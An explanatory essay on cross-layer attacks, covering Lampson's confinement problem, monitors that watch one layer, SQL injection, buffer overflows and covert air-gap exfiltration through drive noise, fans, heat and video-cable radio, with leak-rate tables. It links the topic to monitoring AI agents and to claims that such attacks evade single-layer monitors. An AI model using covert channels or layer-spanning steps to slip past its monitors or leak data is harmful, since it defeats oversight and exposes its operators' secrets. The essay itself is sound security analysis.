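# Attacks that look harmless at every abstraction layer

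## Abstraction layers, interfaces and the physical machine underneath

An abstraction layer is a level at which people describe and use a computer system in one set of terms, without regard to the machinery underneath. Someone who writes an email works with messages and folders. The programmer of the mail service works with variables and files, the designer of the processor with registers and clock cycles, and the physicist who studies the chip with electric charge. All four work with the same machine. Engineers mostly specify, test and guard it one layer at a time, which is enough for most purposes. But in some published attacks, every step follows the rules of the layer at which the attacker takes it, and the steps together still leak secrets or corrupt data that the attacker had no right to access. Known examples exploit the sound or heat a computer gives off, the side effects of reading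 memory very often, or work that a processor does in advance and then discards.

Reading Gmail relies on more layers than a user would guess. Butler Lampson (2020) lists them in *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design*: a web framework and a database, the Chrome browser, the Windows operating system, a virtual machine, the x86 instruction set, an AMD processor, gates, transistors and finally electrons.

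### Why engineers work in layers

Lampson's explanation is that a computer takes too many steps, on too many bits, for a human brain to follow. So the designer of each part writes a specification describing everything its users need to know about what the part does, and nothing about how it does it. Splitting a system into such parts, called modules, is in his words "the only known way to build a large system". Many people can then work in parallel without consulting each other, and one team can rewrite its module without breaking the rest.

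Checking a system also depends on dividing it into modules. If a system has ten modules and each can be in a thousand states, the whole system has up to 10³⁰ joint states, far more than anyone could examine. A tester who checks the modules one at a time has only ten thousand states to examine. Lampson says that both testing and mathematical proof become much easier when the checker has to consider only one module's state.

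Hardware designers also rely on layered design. In *Hardware Security*, a chapter of a British reference work on cyber security, Verbauwhede (2019) counts layered design and automated design tools among the main reasons why chips could keep growing exponentially for decades. She writes that layered design works well for designers who want more speed or lower power consumption, but that "for hardware security, no such general decomposition exists."

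The layers are held together by contracts, the sets of guarantees that each layer provides to the layer above it. Lampson describes a contract as binding both sides: the client above may depend only on what the specification describes, and the service below must deliver that much but may otherwise work in any way. With a wall socket, for example, the householder can count on a certain voltage and plug shape, while the power company can burn gas or run turbines.

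### One memory read, followed downwards

A program can look up the price of an item in a table and copy it into a variable with a single line of the form x := y. Lampson writes the meaning of this line in logic as x′ = y, and v′ = v for every variable v other than x, where a prime marks a variable's value after the line runs. The second condition means that nothing else changes. The language does not specify where in memory the price is stored, how long the copying takes or how much energy it uses.

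A compiler translates the line from source code into machine instructions. One of them will be a load, which copies the contents of a memory address into a register, one of the few storage slots inside the processor. The contract at this level is the instruction set, which fixes what each instruction does to registers and memory. *Learn the architecture* (2019), an introductory guide from the chip designer Arm, also describes "a contract between the hardware and the software", which covers, among other things, the function of each instruction, the number and size of the registers, the levels of privilege and the order in which memory accesses take effect.

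The microarchitecture consists of the caches, predictors and buffers that a particular processor uses to carry out the instruction set. The guide includes the number and sizes of caches here, along with the number of clock cycles an instruction takes. It compares two Arm processors that share an architecture. The Cortex-A53 is designed for low power and executes instructions in order, in 8 stages, while the Cortex-A72 is designed for performance and executes them out of order, in 15 or more. Software that keeps to the architecture runs on either without modification.

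Reineke (2026), in *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts*, gives the relation between the two a precise form. Let A be the set of states that a programmer can see, meaning the contents of registers and memory. The instruction set is a function from A to A, and applying it once executes one instruction. The processor has a larger state, a pair (a, m), where a belongs to A and m records the condition of the caches, predictors and so on. A second function takes each pair to the next, once per clock cycle. For a simple processor that finishes at most one instruction per cycle, correctness then means two things:

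- in the cycles where an instruction finishes, the a-parts run through exactly the sequence that the instruction set prescribes;
- in all other cycles, a stays as it was.

This definition does not limit m or the number of cycles between one instruction and the next. A processor that ran more slowly whenever a secret number was odd would still count as correct. Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala (2026) write in *Granite* that the instruction set "says nothing about timing". The omission is old and was deliberate. In Lampson's paraphrase, Gene Amdahl and his colleagues at IBM defined a computer's architecture as whatever a programmer must understand to write a correct program, meaning one that does not depend on timing.

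To execute the load, the processor first looks in its cache, a small, fast store of recently used data. If the price is there, the load takes a few cycles. If the processor has to go to main memory, Reineke notes, the load may take hundreds. The program receives the same value in both cases, so the contract holds. But the processor keeps the block it fetched in the cache, so the next read from that block will be quick. Any program with access to a clock can notice the difference. On a machine with 32-byte cache blocks, timing can show which block a program has read, though not which byte within it. Software above the interface can therefore observe part of m that the contract does not describe.

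Suppose the price was not in the cache. The request then goes to a memory chip, which stores each bit in a cell, as charge on a tiny capacitor behind a single transistor. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains how such a chip reads. The cells lie in wide rows, and the chip must open a whole row to read any part of it. It first brings the wires that lead out of the cells to a middle voltage. Then it switches on the row's transistors, and each cell shares its charge with its wire. The voltage on the wire moves by a few tens of millivolts, up for a stored 1 and down for a stored 0. Sensitive amplifiers detect the shift and turn it into a definite 0 or 1.

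Reading a cell erases its contents, so the chip must write the value back at the end of the read. Charge also leaks out of cells that nobody reads, so the memory system has to read and rewrite every cell regularly (about every ten milliseconds, according to the lecture) before the data decays. Once a row is open, further reads from it are much faster than the first.

The memory layer guarantees that reading data does not change it. This is normally true of the result, although opening a row of cells physically erases the row and then restores it. The layer's specification leaves out this erasure, the leakage of charge from cells, and any effect this activity might have on neighbouring cells. Rowhammer, an attack in which very frequent reads alter nearby data, depends on that last omission.

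Below the memory chip's interface is the physical hardware, with no further contract about how it behaves. Moving charge is a current, which warms the material it passes through and gives off radio waves when it changes. Some electronic parts also hum audibly under a varying load. The interfaces programmers rely on don't guarantee that the machine will be silent or stay at an even temperature.

### Channels, faults and monitors

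Lampson calls a specification leaky if it omits something a client can observe. He regards some leakiness as unavoidable and often harmless, because specifications are meant to leave out irrelevant detail. Leakiness becomes a security problem when the omitted detail varies with a secret.

An observer then has a side channel, an unintended physical or timing effect that reveals a secret without the cooperation of the program that holds it. Reineke's examples include processors that multiply faster when one of the factors is zero, so a program that multiplies by a secret number leaks information on those machines but may not on others. Pomona College's *Hardware Security* (2026), a set of lecture slides, lists noise, heat and timing as ways in which hardware leaks, and defines a side channel by what an observer can infer from normal execution. Verbauwhede points out that the seals and sensors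 some devices carry to show tampering do not react to an eavesdropper, because the device is working normally.

A covert channel, by contrast, has a willing sender. The sender and receiver deliberately pass data along a path not meant for communication, as when two people agree that a flowerpot on the balcony means "come tonight". NIST, the US standards agency, defines such a transfer in its glossary entry *covert channel* as one that violates the system's security policy but "does not exceed the entities' access authorizations". An inspector who checked both parties' permissions would therefore find them all in order.

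A fault attack makes hardware err, unlike side and covert channels, which carry information out. The error changes stored data or the result of a computation, much as rocking a vending machine can make it drop a chocolate bar nobody paid for. Verbauwhede lists disturbing the clock or power supply, heating and cooling as physical ways to cause such errors. She also recalls that, for one common way of computing signatures in the RSA cryptosystem, anyone who holds one correct and one faulty signature can work out the secret signing key with simple mathematics.

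A monitor is a circuit or program that watches events and raises an alarm. Some chips have monitors on the clock or power supply to catch fault attacks. These are single-layer monitors, which decide whether to raise an alarm based on the events of one layer alone. A joint monitor considers the events of several layers together. The distinction also applies to software, including monitors that watch AI agents, which are AI models that act over many steps by running code and using tools.

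### Lampson's confinement problem

The concern about leaks that break no access rule goes back more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, such as a tax calculator, that belongs to somebody else. Designers already knew how to stop the service from accessing the customer's other data, but they had no comparable way to stop it from sending its owner the data it had rightly received. A customer may notice if the service produces wrong results, but a leak generally leaves no evidence. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem.

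Lampson listed ways a service could leak data to its owner, starting with the obvious ones. The service might keep the data until its owner calls it, write the data to a file in the owner's directory, or send the owner a message. It could also encode information in the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. Restricting the form of bills cuts this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero. Many systems also prevent one program from writing a file while another is reading it. A service with permission only to read could therefore pass on a bit by holding a file open or leaving it closed, and its owner could tell which by trying to use the file. The service could also vary how heavily it computes, which the owner could detect from changes in the speed of the rest of the machine. Lampson credited the file locks and the varying load to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories. The load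 makes a noisy and possibly very slow channel, but Lampson observed that codes from information theory can send a message reliably through it as long as the load has any effect at all.

Lampson sorted the leaks into three kinds. Storage channels, such as the file locks, use anything the operating system keeps that one program can write and another can read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Covert channels, a term he introduced, are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the system. Later writers use the term more broadly and count many of his storage channels as covert.

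Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would certainly solve the problem. Lampson dismissed this rule as impractical, although his own examples showed that even "quite innocuous looking" requests to the operating system can result in leaks. He proposed instead that a confined program may call only programs that are themselves confined or that the customer trusts, and that the customer should determine everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the service down or making unneeded disk accesses on its behalf. Where enforcement required too many resources, the customer could accept a limit on how fast data leaks.

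According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner found in his 1975 reply that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but closing the covert ones seemed to slow the system unreasonably. One possible remedy was to give each program a virtual clock that advances only with the program's own activity, but it was unclear whether this could work, because users can also tell time from outside the system.

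Lampson's remedy requires the designer to list every channel and then block each one, but he thought it unlikely that any rigorous method could find them all in a system of even moderate complexity. For the sake of argument, he treated his own list as complete. Every item on it is at the level of the operating system, which deals with files, messages, bills and schedules. The list does not include the chip's temperature or the charge in a memory cell.

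Piessens (2020), in *Security across abstraction layers*, notes that a reader can often learn what an application does from its source code alone, but that many important security problems can be understood only by knowing how several layers work. An attack of this sort is called a cross-layer attack. Lampson's leaking service had permission to open the files it opened, and no rule governed how hard it computed. The harm came from how the steps were arranged, though in his examples a suspicious designer could still have found that arrangement by studying the operating system. The memory read passed through half a dozen layers, each with its own contract and omissions, so it raises the more general question of whether a harmful act can consist entirely of steps that are harmless in every layer's terms.

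## What it means for an action to look harmless at a layer

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about risks from AI, argues that a cross-layer attack need not look like an attack at any one layer, where its steps "just look like random actions". His example is a program that varies a hard drive's speed so that a nearby microphone can pick up data from the sound. He concludes that nobody can discover such an attack, or secure a system against it, by reasoning about one layer at a time.

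Whether he is right depends on what it means to look random. A drive that keeps changing speed for no apparent reason breaks no rule, and nothing in its list of commands describes theft. But an engineer monitoring drive speeds might notice the odd behavior without knowing its purpose. "Harmless" can mean at least four things here, and a step can be harmless in one sense but not in the others.

### Four senses of "harmless"

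Suppose somebody has to judge a step using only the description of the layer where it happens.

- The step is permitted if the layer's rules allow this user or program to take it.
- It is ordinary if innocent users take steps that look the same, about as often.
- Its harm is inexpressible if no statement in the layer's own vocabulary describes the damage.
- It leaves the layer intact if the layer's own data and workings are in as good a state afterwards as before.

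Five everyday examples show that these come apart.

| Step | Permitted | Ordinary | Harm inexpressible | Layer intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program tries to open a file it has no right to, and the operating system refuses | no | yes | yes (there is none) | yes |
| An employee copies the whole customer list on her last night at work | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Through a bug in the operating system, one user reads another's private file | no | yes | no | yes |
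| A clerk replaces a supplier's account number in a database with his own | yes | yes | yes | no |
| An administrator deletes the wrong table from a database | yes | yes | no | no |

Healthy machines routinely produce refused attempts, for example when a search tool runs through folders that belong to other people. The departing employee is allowed to open each customer's record. Only the quantity and the hour are unusual, and the file system has no way to represent a plan to join a competitor. The database can check that an account number has the right number of digits, and the one the clerk entered does. The data is now false, but only somebody who knows whose account it is can tell.

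Permission is the sense that comes up most often in definitions of hacking. Schneier on Security's *The Coming AI Hackers* defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated, and says hacking means "following the rules, but subverting their intent". Lampson's leaking tax calculator fits this definition, as does any covert channel under NIST's definition. A monitor that only enforces permissions will miss every attack of this kind, however well its rules do what their author meant. But permission is the easiest test for an attacker to pass, and a permitted step may still look strange or do visible damage.

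Whether a step is ordinary depends on what the observer compares it with and over how long a period. Each memory read in a Rowhammer attack is ordinary on its own, but the number of reads may not be.

Even a crude attack can evade a monitor if it looks ordinary. In a routing attack, someone diverts internet traffic meant for one network to another. According to Princeton CITP's *Cross-Layer Security*, such an attack looks very similar to innocent events at the level of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. Those events include a website moving to a new hosting company or changing the certificates that verify its identity. Defences that work only at this level therefore risk blocking legitimate sites, and several have failed. Distinguishing an attack from these events requires information about the route the data took, which HTTP does not carry.

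Ruthenis's conclusion holds only if the layer's vocabulary cannot express the harm, so that no amount of reasoning in those terms can reveal it. It isn't enough for a step to be permitted, because an observer at that layer may still find it unusual, or for it to be ordinary, because a rule may still forbid it. A hard drive's commands, for example, refer to blocks, reads, writes and speeds, so nobody can work out from them that a salary list has been copied outside the company.

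Even then, only half of his conclusion follows. People can secure a layer against an attack they cannot describe in that layer's terms by forbidding something broader. A firm could run its drives at one fixed speed or ban microphones from the server room, and it could write either rule without mentioning salaries. Such rules also stop honest uses, which is why Lampson rejected forbidding confined programs to call any other programs. Somebody also has to choose what to forbid. A drive can do many things, and the reason for restricting its speed comes from knowing about microphones.

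A step can also pass all four tests and still hurt somebody. The security writer Bruce Schneier once opened a children's ant farm and found a card for ordering live ants by mail. He noticed that the company would send them to anyone he named. An order with a neighbour's address on it is permitted and looks like every other order. The company's records stay accurate, and the order form has no field for whether the neighbour wants the ants.

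### Layers that somebody watches

Attacks that look harmless at every layer are much rarer than attacks that look harmless at every layer somebody watches. The routing attack is the more common kind. Networks announce to each other which internet addresses they can deliver to, and the attacker's network announces addresses that belong to someone else. An observer at the routing level with a list of the rightful owners could see what was wrong. The attack is inconspicuous only to the people who build browsers and websites.

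Most organisations watch a few layers closely and others not at all. They may log who opened which file, but few record the noise their computers make. An attack could be discovered at that layer alone if someone in the room heard a drive changing pitch in a regular rhythm and became curious, but this is unlikely.

The claim that an attack is harmless at every layer only makes sense for a list of layers fixed in advance, each with its own vocabulary. Otherwise, anyone could describe the harm directly, as in "the salary list reached a stranger," and count the terms of that description as a layer at which the attack is harmful. For a computer, the natural list is the one engineers already use, from the application down to the circuits.

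An attack is then harmless at every layer on the list, in the demanding sense, if nobody can describe the harm without combining terms from two or more of these layers. An example of such a description is "The speed of the drive follows the digits of the salary list." The salary list is in the application's vocabulary and the speed of the drive is in the drive's, but neither vocabulary includes both.

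The same attack can fit within one layer or cross a boundary, depending on how finely people divide the system. More attacks fit within a layer if the operating system and its disks count as one, and more cross a boundary if every driver and cache is a layer of its own.

### Why the layers' vocabularies don't match

In *On Seeing Through and Unseeing*, the essayist Gwern gives a general reason why harm at one level can be invisible at another: properties such as permission "have no existence at the lower levels." An explanation of permission in terms of bits must eventually reach a level where the bits no longer express permission and there is only a circuit that goes one way or the other. In the same way, an explanation of colour in terms of atoms has to end with things that have no colour.

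On this account, hackers ignore the upper description and work with the lower one. Gwern contrasts them with mathematicians, who might restate a program in more and more abstract terms until it is obviously correct, whereas a hacker would rather translate it into its most concrete form and look for a case in which it fails. The essay's examples are mostly physical. A hotel burglar found the door to the manager's office too closely guarded, so he went into the suite next door and cut through the wall. At Los Alamos, the physicist Richard Feynman got classified papers out of locked drawers by reaching in from underneath. Gwern says hackers find side channels by going below the bits and measuring the electricity and heat.

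Gwern goes on to say that ways round the upper level's rules must exist unless somebody carefully engineers them away, which is a stronger claim than the argument supports. The atoms in a bank vault's wall don't encode permissions any more than those in a hotel partition do, but a drywall knife won't cut through the vault. The argument shows only that a rule at the upper level doesn't by itself create protection at the lower level. The protection has to come from how somebody built the system, and whether they built it well enough is a separate question for each system. The essay's burglars are also a selected group, since those who were stopped by a thick wall left no stories.

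In *Software Security – The Dangers of Abstraction* (2009), Dieter Gollmann argues that many well-known security flaws come from a mismatch between the abstract concepts programmers use and how the machine implements them. His case studies include characters, integers, variables and transactions. In arithmetic, integers have no upper limit, but an unsigned eight-bit integer can only hold values from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 gives 0. A program may check whether two pieces of data will fit in some space by adding their lengths. The check is correct in ordinary arithmetic, and the addition is correct by the processor's rules, but if the total wraps round to a small number, data that is far too large passes the check.

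*Holographic Vulnerability Studies* (Crandall and Oliveira, 2012) defines vulnerabilities as fractures in how different layers interpret the same information. Some difference in interpretation is normal. For example, a web request is a string of bytes at one layer, a request for a page at another, and in part a file name at a third. The paper compares these interpretations to views of a holographic rabbit, which changes as the viewer walks around it but remains a rabbit. If it turns into a cat from one angle, the hologram has a fracture. The equivalent in a computer would be bytes that one layer interprets as a file name and another as a return pointer, the stored address where the processor resumes after finishing the current piece of code.

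One of Crandall and Oliveira's shorter examples is a buffer overflow. A web server sets aside 512 bytes for each incoming request but doesn't check the request's length. The return pointer is stored beyond that space, so a request that is too long can overwrite it and let the sender decide what the processor does next. Crandall and Oliveira look at how much information gets from the request into the pointer. Even a normal request conveys some, because an unchanged pointer implies that the request had an end marker in its first 512 bytes. If the designer expects a fraction p of requests to be short enough, a normal request conveys −log₂ p bits, which is about a seventieth of a bit for p = 0.99. A request that replaces the whole pointer conveys 32 bits.

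Requests that replace only one, two or three bytes of the pointer produce intermediate steps at slightly more than 8, 16 and 24 bits. A plot of this quantity over all possible requests would therefore be nearly flat, then rise steeply in steps. That rise is the vulnerability, and it occurs where the program's handling of web requests meets the processor's conventions for storing return pointers. A tester who tried only short requests would never come near it.

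They want this to replace the usual catalogues of flaws, which need a new heading whenever someone invents a new type of attack and often have several places for the same one. They suggest three broad classes as examples:

- information about the security of one object affects a decision about another;
- information from a program's input affects which instructions the program executes next;
- something that identifies one person affects a decision about whether to admit a different person.

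In each class, information influences a decision that it should not influence, or influences it more than it should. This description fits attacks that arrive as input better than it fits the noisy hard drive, where information flows out and no layer misinterprets anything. Crandall and Oliveira count leaks as unwanted information flow, so their general framework can include them, but the image of the rabbit that becomes a cat doesn't help much here.

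A buffer overflow also does not look harmless at the level of the programming language. C, the language in the example, does not allow a program to write past the end of an array. A check for this would stop the attack, and the only difficulty is that C programs usually run without one.

What happens after the overflow is closer to what Ruthenis describes. A programmer has in mind a machine with a limited set of states and certain moves between them, but the computer that runs the program has vastly more states. If some input pushes it into a state that doesn't correspond to anything in the programmer's design, the program's instructions keep operating on that state, with results that nobody planned. The security researcher Thomas Dullien (2017), whose work Gwern's essay sets out to extend, calls this accidental computer a "weird machine". An attacker can then choose further inputs as though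 writing a program for it.

One common defence ensures that no area of memory is both writable and executable, so that attackers cannot supply their own code. Crandall and Oliveira note that attackers have defeated it by stringing together short pieces of code that the system already contains. Each piece is legitimate code in executable memory, and the processor executes every instruction exactly as the instruction set prescribes. Nothing in the instruction set defines what the programmer wanted, so the attack cannot be described as an error at that layer.

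### SQL injection

Piessens writes about what it takes to understand a cross-layer attack, while Ruthenis makes a claim about detecting one, and one is often possible without the other. According to the programming blog Made of Bugs, the trickiest ordinary bugs tend to span several layers and are often impossible to understand at any one of them. People still notice these bugs because the program crashes or gives a wrong answer.

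SQL injection makes it hard to equate crossing layers with looking harmless. Programs send commands to many databases in a language called SQL. When a visitor logs in to a website, the site may build a command by inserting the name the visitor typed between quotation marks in a template. The designer assumes that whatever the visitor types will remain a name. But the database uses the quotation marks to tell where the name ends, so if the visitor's text contains one, the database reads the text after it as part of the command. In Crandall and Oliveira's example, the database then deletes its entire table of users.

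At the website's level, the text is harmless in nearly every sense. It is a string of characters, and the site accepts any string. Apostrophes, which SQL treats as quotation marks, are normal in names such as O'Brien. A whole command in the name field would look odd to a person, but it doesn't affect the site's own data, and the deletion of a database table can't be described in terms of the names and passwords the site handles.

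"The table of users no longer exists" fully describes the damage in the database's own terms. The command may also be unusual, since a login page normally only looks things up and doesn't need to delete anything. So a single-layer monitor on the database could raise a justified alarm without any information about the website.

Such a monitor could not explain the attack. The database receives one piece of text from a website that there is good reason to trust, and nothing in the text marks where the site's words end and the visitor's begin. The usual remedy is for the website to send the command and the visitor's data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Finding this remedy takes knowledge of both layers. A database administrator working alone could limit the website's account to lookups, which would have saved the table of users, but a manipulated lookup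 might still return somebody else's record.

SQL injection therefore shows that a cross-layer attack can look harmful at some layer. This is consistent with Ruthenis's claim, which is only that such an attack doesn't necessarily look meaningful within one layer. But it means that showing an attack crosses layers doesn't prove that no single-layer monitor could have caught it. Anyone who claims that still has to check each layer and say in which sense the steps there were harmless.

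### Harm spread over time or between people

An attacker can also hide harm from a monitor by spreading it over time. In one well-known flaw, a program with high privileges opens a file on behalf of an ordinary user. The program first checks whether the user may access the file, then opens it. If the user changes what the file's name refers to between the check and the opening, the program opens a file that the user had no right to access. Each step is permitted on its own, since the program may check access and open the file, and the user may change the name. Crandall and Oliveira, who use this flaw as their running example, trace descriptions of it to studies from 1976 and 1978.

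They classify the flaw as one in which security information about one object affects a decision about another. But it can be described fully in terms of the file system, because the name referred to one file during the check and a different one during the opening. A monitor that recorded the whole sequence could detect the attack at that layer, and a system that performed the check and the opening as a single step would prevent it.

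Several people can divide up a harmful act in much the same way. One employee adds a fictitious supplier to a firm's records, and another approves the supplier's invoice. Adding suppliers and approving invoices are both part of their jobs. The accounts contain all the evidence of the fraud, and anyone can see it by comparing both entries with the list of goods the firm has received.

To tell these cases from a cross-layer attack, we can ask whether a complete record of one layer, covering every step by every person and program from the beginning, would be enough to describe the harm. If so, the attacker only split the harm up within that layer, and the remedy is a monitor with a longer memory or a view of more people's actions. If not, the attack crosses layers. Lampson's file-lock channel is split between two programs within the operating system, because a full record of that layer would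 show what both programs did with the file. The hard drive attack crosses layers, because a full record of the commands to the drive would contain every change of speed but nothing about the microphone.

One objection to this test is that the lowest layer of a computer determines all the others. A complete record of the charge in every cell and wire would contain the salary list, the program and the behaviour of the drive, so someone with unlimited patience could work out from it that the drive was following the list. But they would need to know how the machine represents files as patterns of charge, which they couldn't learn from a description of the charge. That knowledge comes from the layers above, so they would be reasoning about several layers at once. The record would also omit the microphone, which is not part of the computer.

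An attacker can combine all these kinds of concealment. One person can put the program on the machine and another can bring the microphone, possibly months apart. A monitor that keeps a longer history would connect more of the program's steps, and one that tracks several people might link the two visitors, but neither could detect from the drive's commands alone that anyone was listening.

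## Sending data by sound, heat and radio emissions

Organisations with very sensitive data, such as armed forces and banks, often keep some of their computers air-gapped, with no cable or wireless link to an outside network. An air gap closes the routes a computer is meant to communicate through, but the computer still makes noise, gives off heat and emits radio waves. *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security in neurotechnology, notes that the power any computing device draws and the radiation it emits vary with the data it processes.

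An outsider can listen to a computer's sound, heat or radio emissions as a side channel, which requires no access to the machine but reveals only what it happens to give off. To use the emissions as a covert channel, the outsider has to get software onto the machine to signal deliberately, and that software can send any file it can open.

### Listening to accidental emissions

A computer sends a picture to its screen as a rapid stream of values, point by point and row by row, and the changing current in the cable gives off radio waves. A receiver that picks up these waves and stays synchronized with the rows can reconstruct the picture. Wim van Eck did this in 1985 from a considerable distance, using a modified television set. Guri, Kedma and colleagues (2014) say in *AirHopper* that his experiment took only fairly ordinary equipment and skills.

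Digital video cables still leak what a screen shows. In *Improved Video Eavesdropping using Pixel Clock Tracking and Complex-Domain Averaging*, O'Connell and Kuhn turned the emissions of an HDMI cable into live video that approximates the target's screen. They used inexpensive equipment that anyone can buy, and the target was an air-gapped Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Long, Jiang and colleagues reconstructed the images from cameras built into small devices, often from more than two metres away.

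The sounds a computer makes can reveal secret data, even data that never appears on a screen. *DiskFiltration* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 2013 Daniel Genkin, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer showed how to reconstruct encryption keys from the noise a computer's processor makes as it works.

In all these cases the computer takes only the steps it would have taken anyway. Each step is permitted and ordinary, leaves every layer intact, and does no harm that can be described in that layer's terms. A perfect log of the machine would be identical with and without a listener, so no monitor that reads only such logs can detect one. Of all the attacks considered so far, this comes closest to being harmless at every layer of the computer. But the listener can't choose what the computer processes, and so can't obtain a file that nobody opens.

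### Signals sent by sound

Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have published many experiments with deliberate signals. Usually, malicious software already running on an isolated computer collects a secret, such as a password, and varies some physical activity to match the secret's bits. A nearby device, often a phone that the attacker has also infected, detects the variation, recovers the bits and forwards them over its own connection.

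*DiskFiltration* sends data through the noise of a hard drive's arm, which carries the reading head across a spinning disc. The arm makes a noise each time it moves to another track, a movement called a seek, and software can cause seeks by requesting data stored in different places. Guri and colleagues used a phone to record several desktop computers in a laboratory with seven workstations and the air conditioning running. They report a range of up to two metres and a rate of 180 bits per minute (3 bits per second), which they reached with almost no errors in quiet places. The recordings they show, made from half a metre to two metres away, were slower, at one to five seconds per bit.

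The attack needs a mechanical drive, so the paper's surest remedy is to replace it with a solid-state drive, which has no moving parts. Its other suggestions include quieter drives, enclosures, and a ban on phones and other recording devices near sensitive computers. Noise detectors work only in quiet rooms, and masking the sound with constant noise would disturb people working nearby. Security software could look for suspicious patterns of seeks, but according to the paper, malicious seeks are hard to tell from legitimate ones, and malware deep in the operating system could interfere with the check.

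A drive's motor turns at a constant speed, and Guri and colleagues write that software cannot control the noise of the rotation. The attack they built therefore does not leak a salary list by varying the drive's speed. A rule that drives must run at one fixed speed would achieve nothing, because they already do.

Another of the group's studies, *Fansmitter* (Guri, Solewicz and colleagues, 2016), sent passwords and encryption keys to a phone up to eight metres away by varying the speed of a computer's cooling fans. The data rate was at most 900 bits per hour. The computer must have a fan whose speed software can set, which rules out some older models. The fan noise is also well within the range of human hearing.

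Neither method needs loudspeakers, which secure sites often remove to stop earlier methods based on computer speakers. Lampson's remedy for the confinement problem depended on a complete list of channels, and researchers added these two to the list within a few months of each other.

Computers that still have speakers remain exposed. *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) uses a smartwatch to pick up sound from a computer that is too high-pitched for most people to notice. Both the computer and the watch must be running malicious software. Guri reports distances of more than six metres and rates of up to 50 bits per second. Typing noise hardly interferes, but reception depends on the angle of the wrist and whether the wearer's body is in the way.

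These figures are based on little data. In one series of tests with a laptop at 50 bits per second, every bit was wrong at eight metres, but none was wrong at nine. Nearly all the error rates are 0, 100 per cent or a small multiple of one twenty-fourth, which suggests that each comes from a single message of about 24 bits. The study is good evidence that a watch can receive such signals, but weaker evidence of how reliably it does so at a given distance.

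Guri discusses banning watches, which is hard to enforce, and installing ultrasound detectors, which motion sensors and machinery can set off. Jamming might disturb medical and industrial sensors. Software in the computer's audio system could filter out suspicious sounds. Removing or disabling speakers and microphones is the most restrictive option, and he considers it highly effective.

### Heat and radio

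Heat is the slowest of the group's channels. A processor gets warmer when it works hard, and the fans blow the warm air out of the case. The temperature sensors that protect a neighbouring computer from overheating also detect this warm air. In *BitWhisper*, Guri (2015) used this to send between 1 and 8 bits per hour from one desktop computer to another up to 40 centimetres away.

With the two machines side by side, the receiver took three minutes to warm by 1°C and 26 minutes to warm by 4°C. At 30 to 35 centimetres it warmed by 1°C at most, and beyond 40 centimetres it registered no change. The attacker has to infect both machines, and they have to stand next to each other. This arrangement is plausible because employees who use an isolated network often have a second computer at the same desk for the internet. These measurements suggest that moving the two machines further apart would be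 a simple defence.

The sender also worked from inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on the real one, although the receiver warmed by 3°C instead of 4°C. The virtual machine kept its programs' files and memory separate from everything else on the real computer, but the programs still ran on the real processor and heated it.

Heat can travel in both directions, so an attacker could also use it to send short commands to the isolated machine. *Talking to the Airgap* (2025) demonstrates that an infected device can also receive radio commands through its own physical structure, even if it contains no radio receiver, microphone or other sensor.

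Radio signals carry data much faster than heat does. In *AirHopper*, malicious software displays images that make the video cable emit signals in or near the FM broadcast band, and an infected phone with an FM receiver picks them up. Guri and colleagues report 13 to 60 bytes per second at one to seven metres. An unshielded extension cable increased the range to 22 metres. In the phone they tested, the headphone cord served as the aerial. They recommend properly shielded cables and zones where nobody may carry a phone or other radio receiver.

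Later studies achieved higher rates. *RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) sent 1,000 bits per second by radio from the connections between a computer's processor and its memory. *TEMPEST-LoRa* (2025), which uses the video cable, reached either a range of 87.5 metres or a rate of 21,600 bits per second.

The largest advance comes from *TrojPix*, a Shandong University paper by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. *TrojPix* also makes the video cable transmit, but with changes to the picture so slight that none of 50 volunteers noticed them. The software needs no special privileges. The receiver is a commercial radio with an antenna, so the attacker doesn't have to infect a phone.

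They report a peak rate of 8.1 million bits per second at 20 metres, and they sent a 10-megabyte file over 10 metres without errors in 41.6 seconds. Signals also passed through 30 centimetres of concrete. Their maximum range of 208 metres is based on only one complete packet of data, received outdoors. At 120 metres, the receiver got 91 per cent of the raw bits right.

Extra shielding around the cable weakened the signal without blocking it, and the success rate stayed above 91 per cent at 20 metres. Zhang and colleagues think a video connection that doesn't leak this way, such as optical fibre, would be more effective.

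### What the rates imply

Whether such a channel is dangerous depends on how long the secret is. *BeatCoin* (2018), a study of cryptocurrency wallets on air-gapped computers, compares channels by the time each takes to leak a 256-bit private key, which is enough to spend the owner's money. At the hard drive's 3 bits per second, leaking the key takes about 85 seconds. Leaking one terabyte, the capacity of an ordinary drive, would take about 85,000 years at the same rate.

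The table repeats the calculation for the other channels. It uses the highest published rate for each channel except the last, where it uses the rate of the 10-megabyte transfer. All the times assume that transmission is uninterrupted.

| Channel | Rate | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 8 bits per hour | 32 hours | 114 million years |
| Fan noise | 900 bits per hour | 17 minutes | 1 million years |
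| Hard-drive noise | 3 bits per second | 85 seconds | 85,000 years |
| Ultrasound to a watch | 50 bits per second | 5 seconds | 5,100 years |
| Video cable to a phone | 480 bits per second | half a second | 530 years |
| Video cable to a dedicated receiver | 2 million bits per second | about 0.1 milliseconds | 46 days |

The top five channels threaten very little besides short secrets. *AirHopper* makes a similar distinction. At the slower of its two rates, a 100-byte password file takes 8 seconds and a day's recorded typing takes about ten minutes, which Guri and colleagues consider acceptable for an attacker. A half-megabyte document takes almost 11 hours, which they consider unacceptable. Adding error detection makes each transfer more than a third longer. Heat is marginal even for sending a key, so *BeatCoin* calls it less relevant.

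A short secret can be valuable. For example, someone who has already stolen an encrypted backup needs only the key to read all of it. Lampson suggested that a customer might accept a limit on how fast data leaks, but to keep a 256-bit key from leaking in full within a year, the limit would have to be below one bit every 34 hours.

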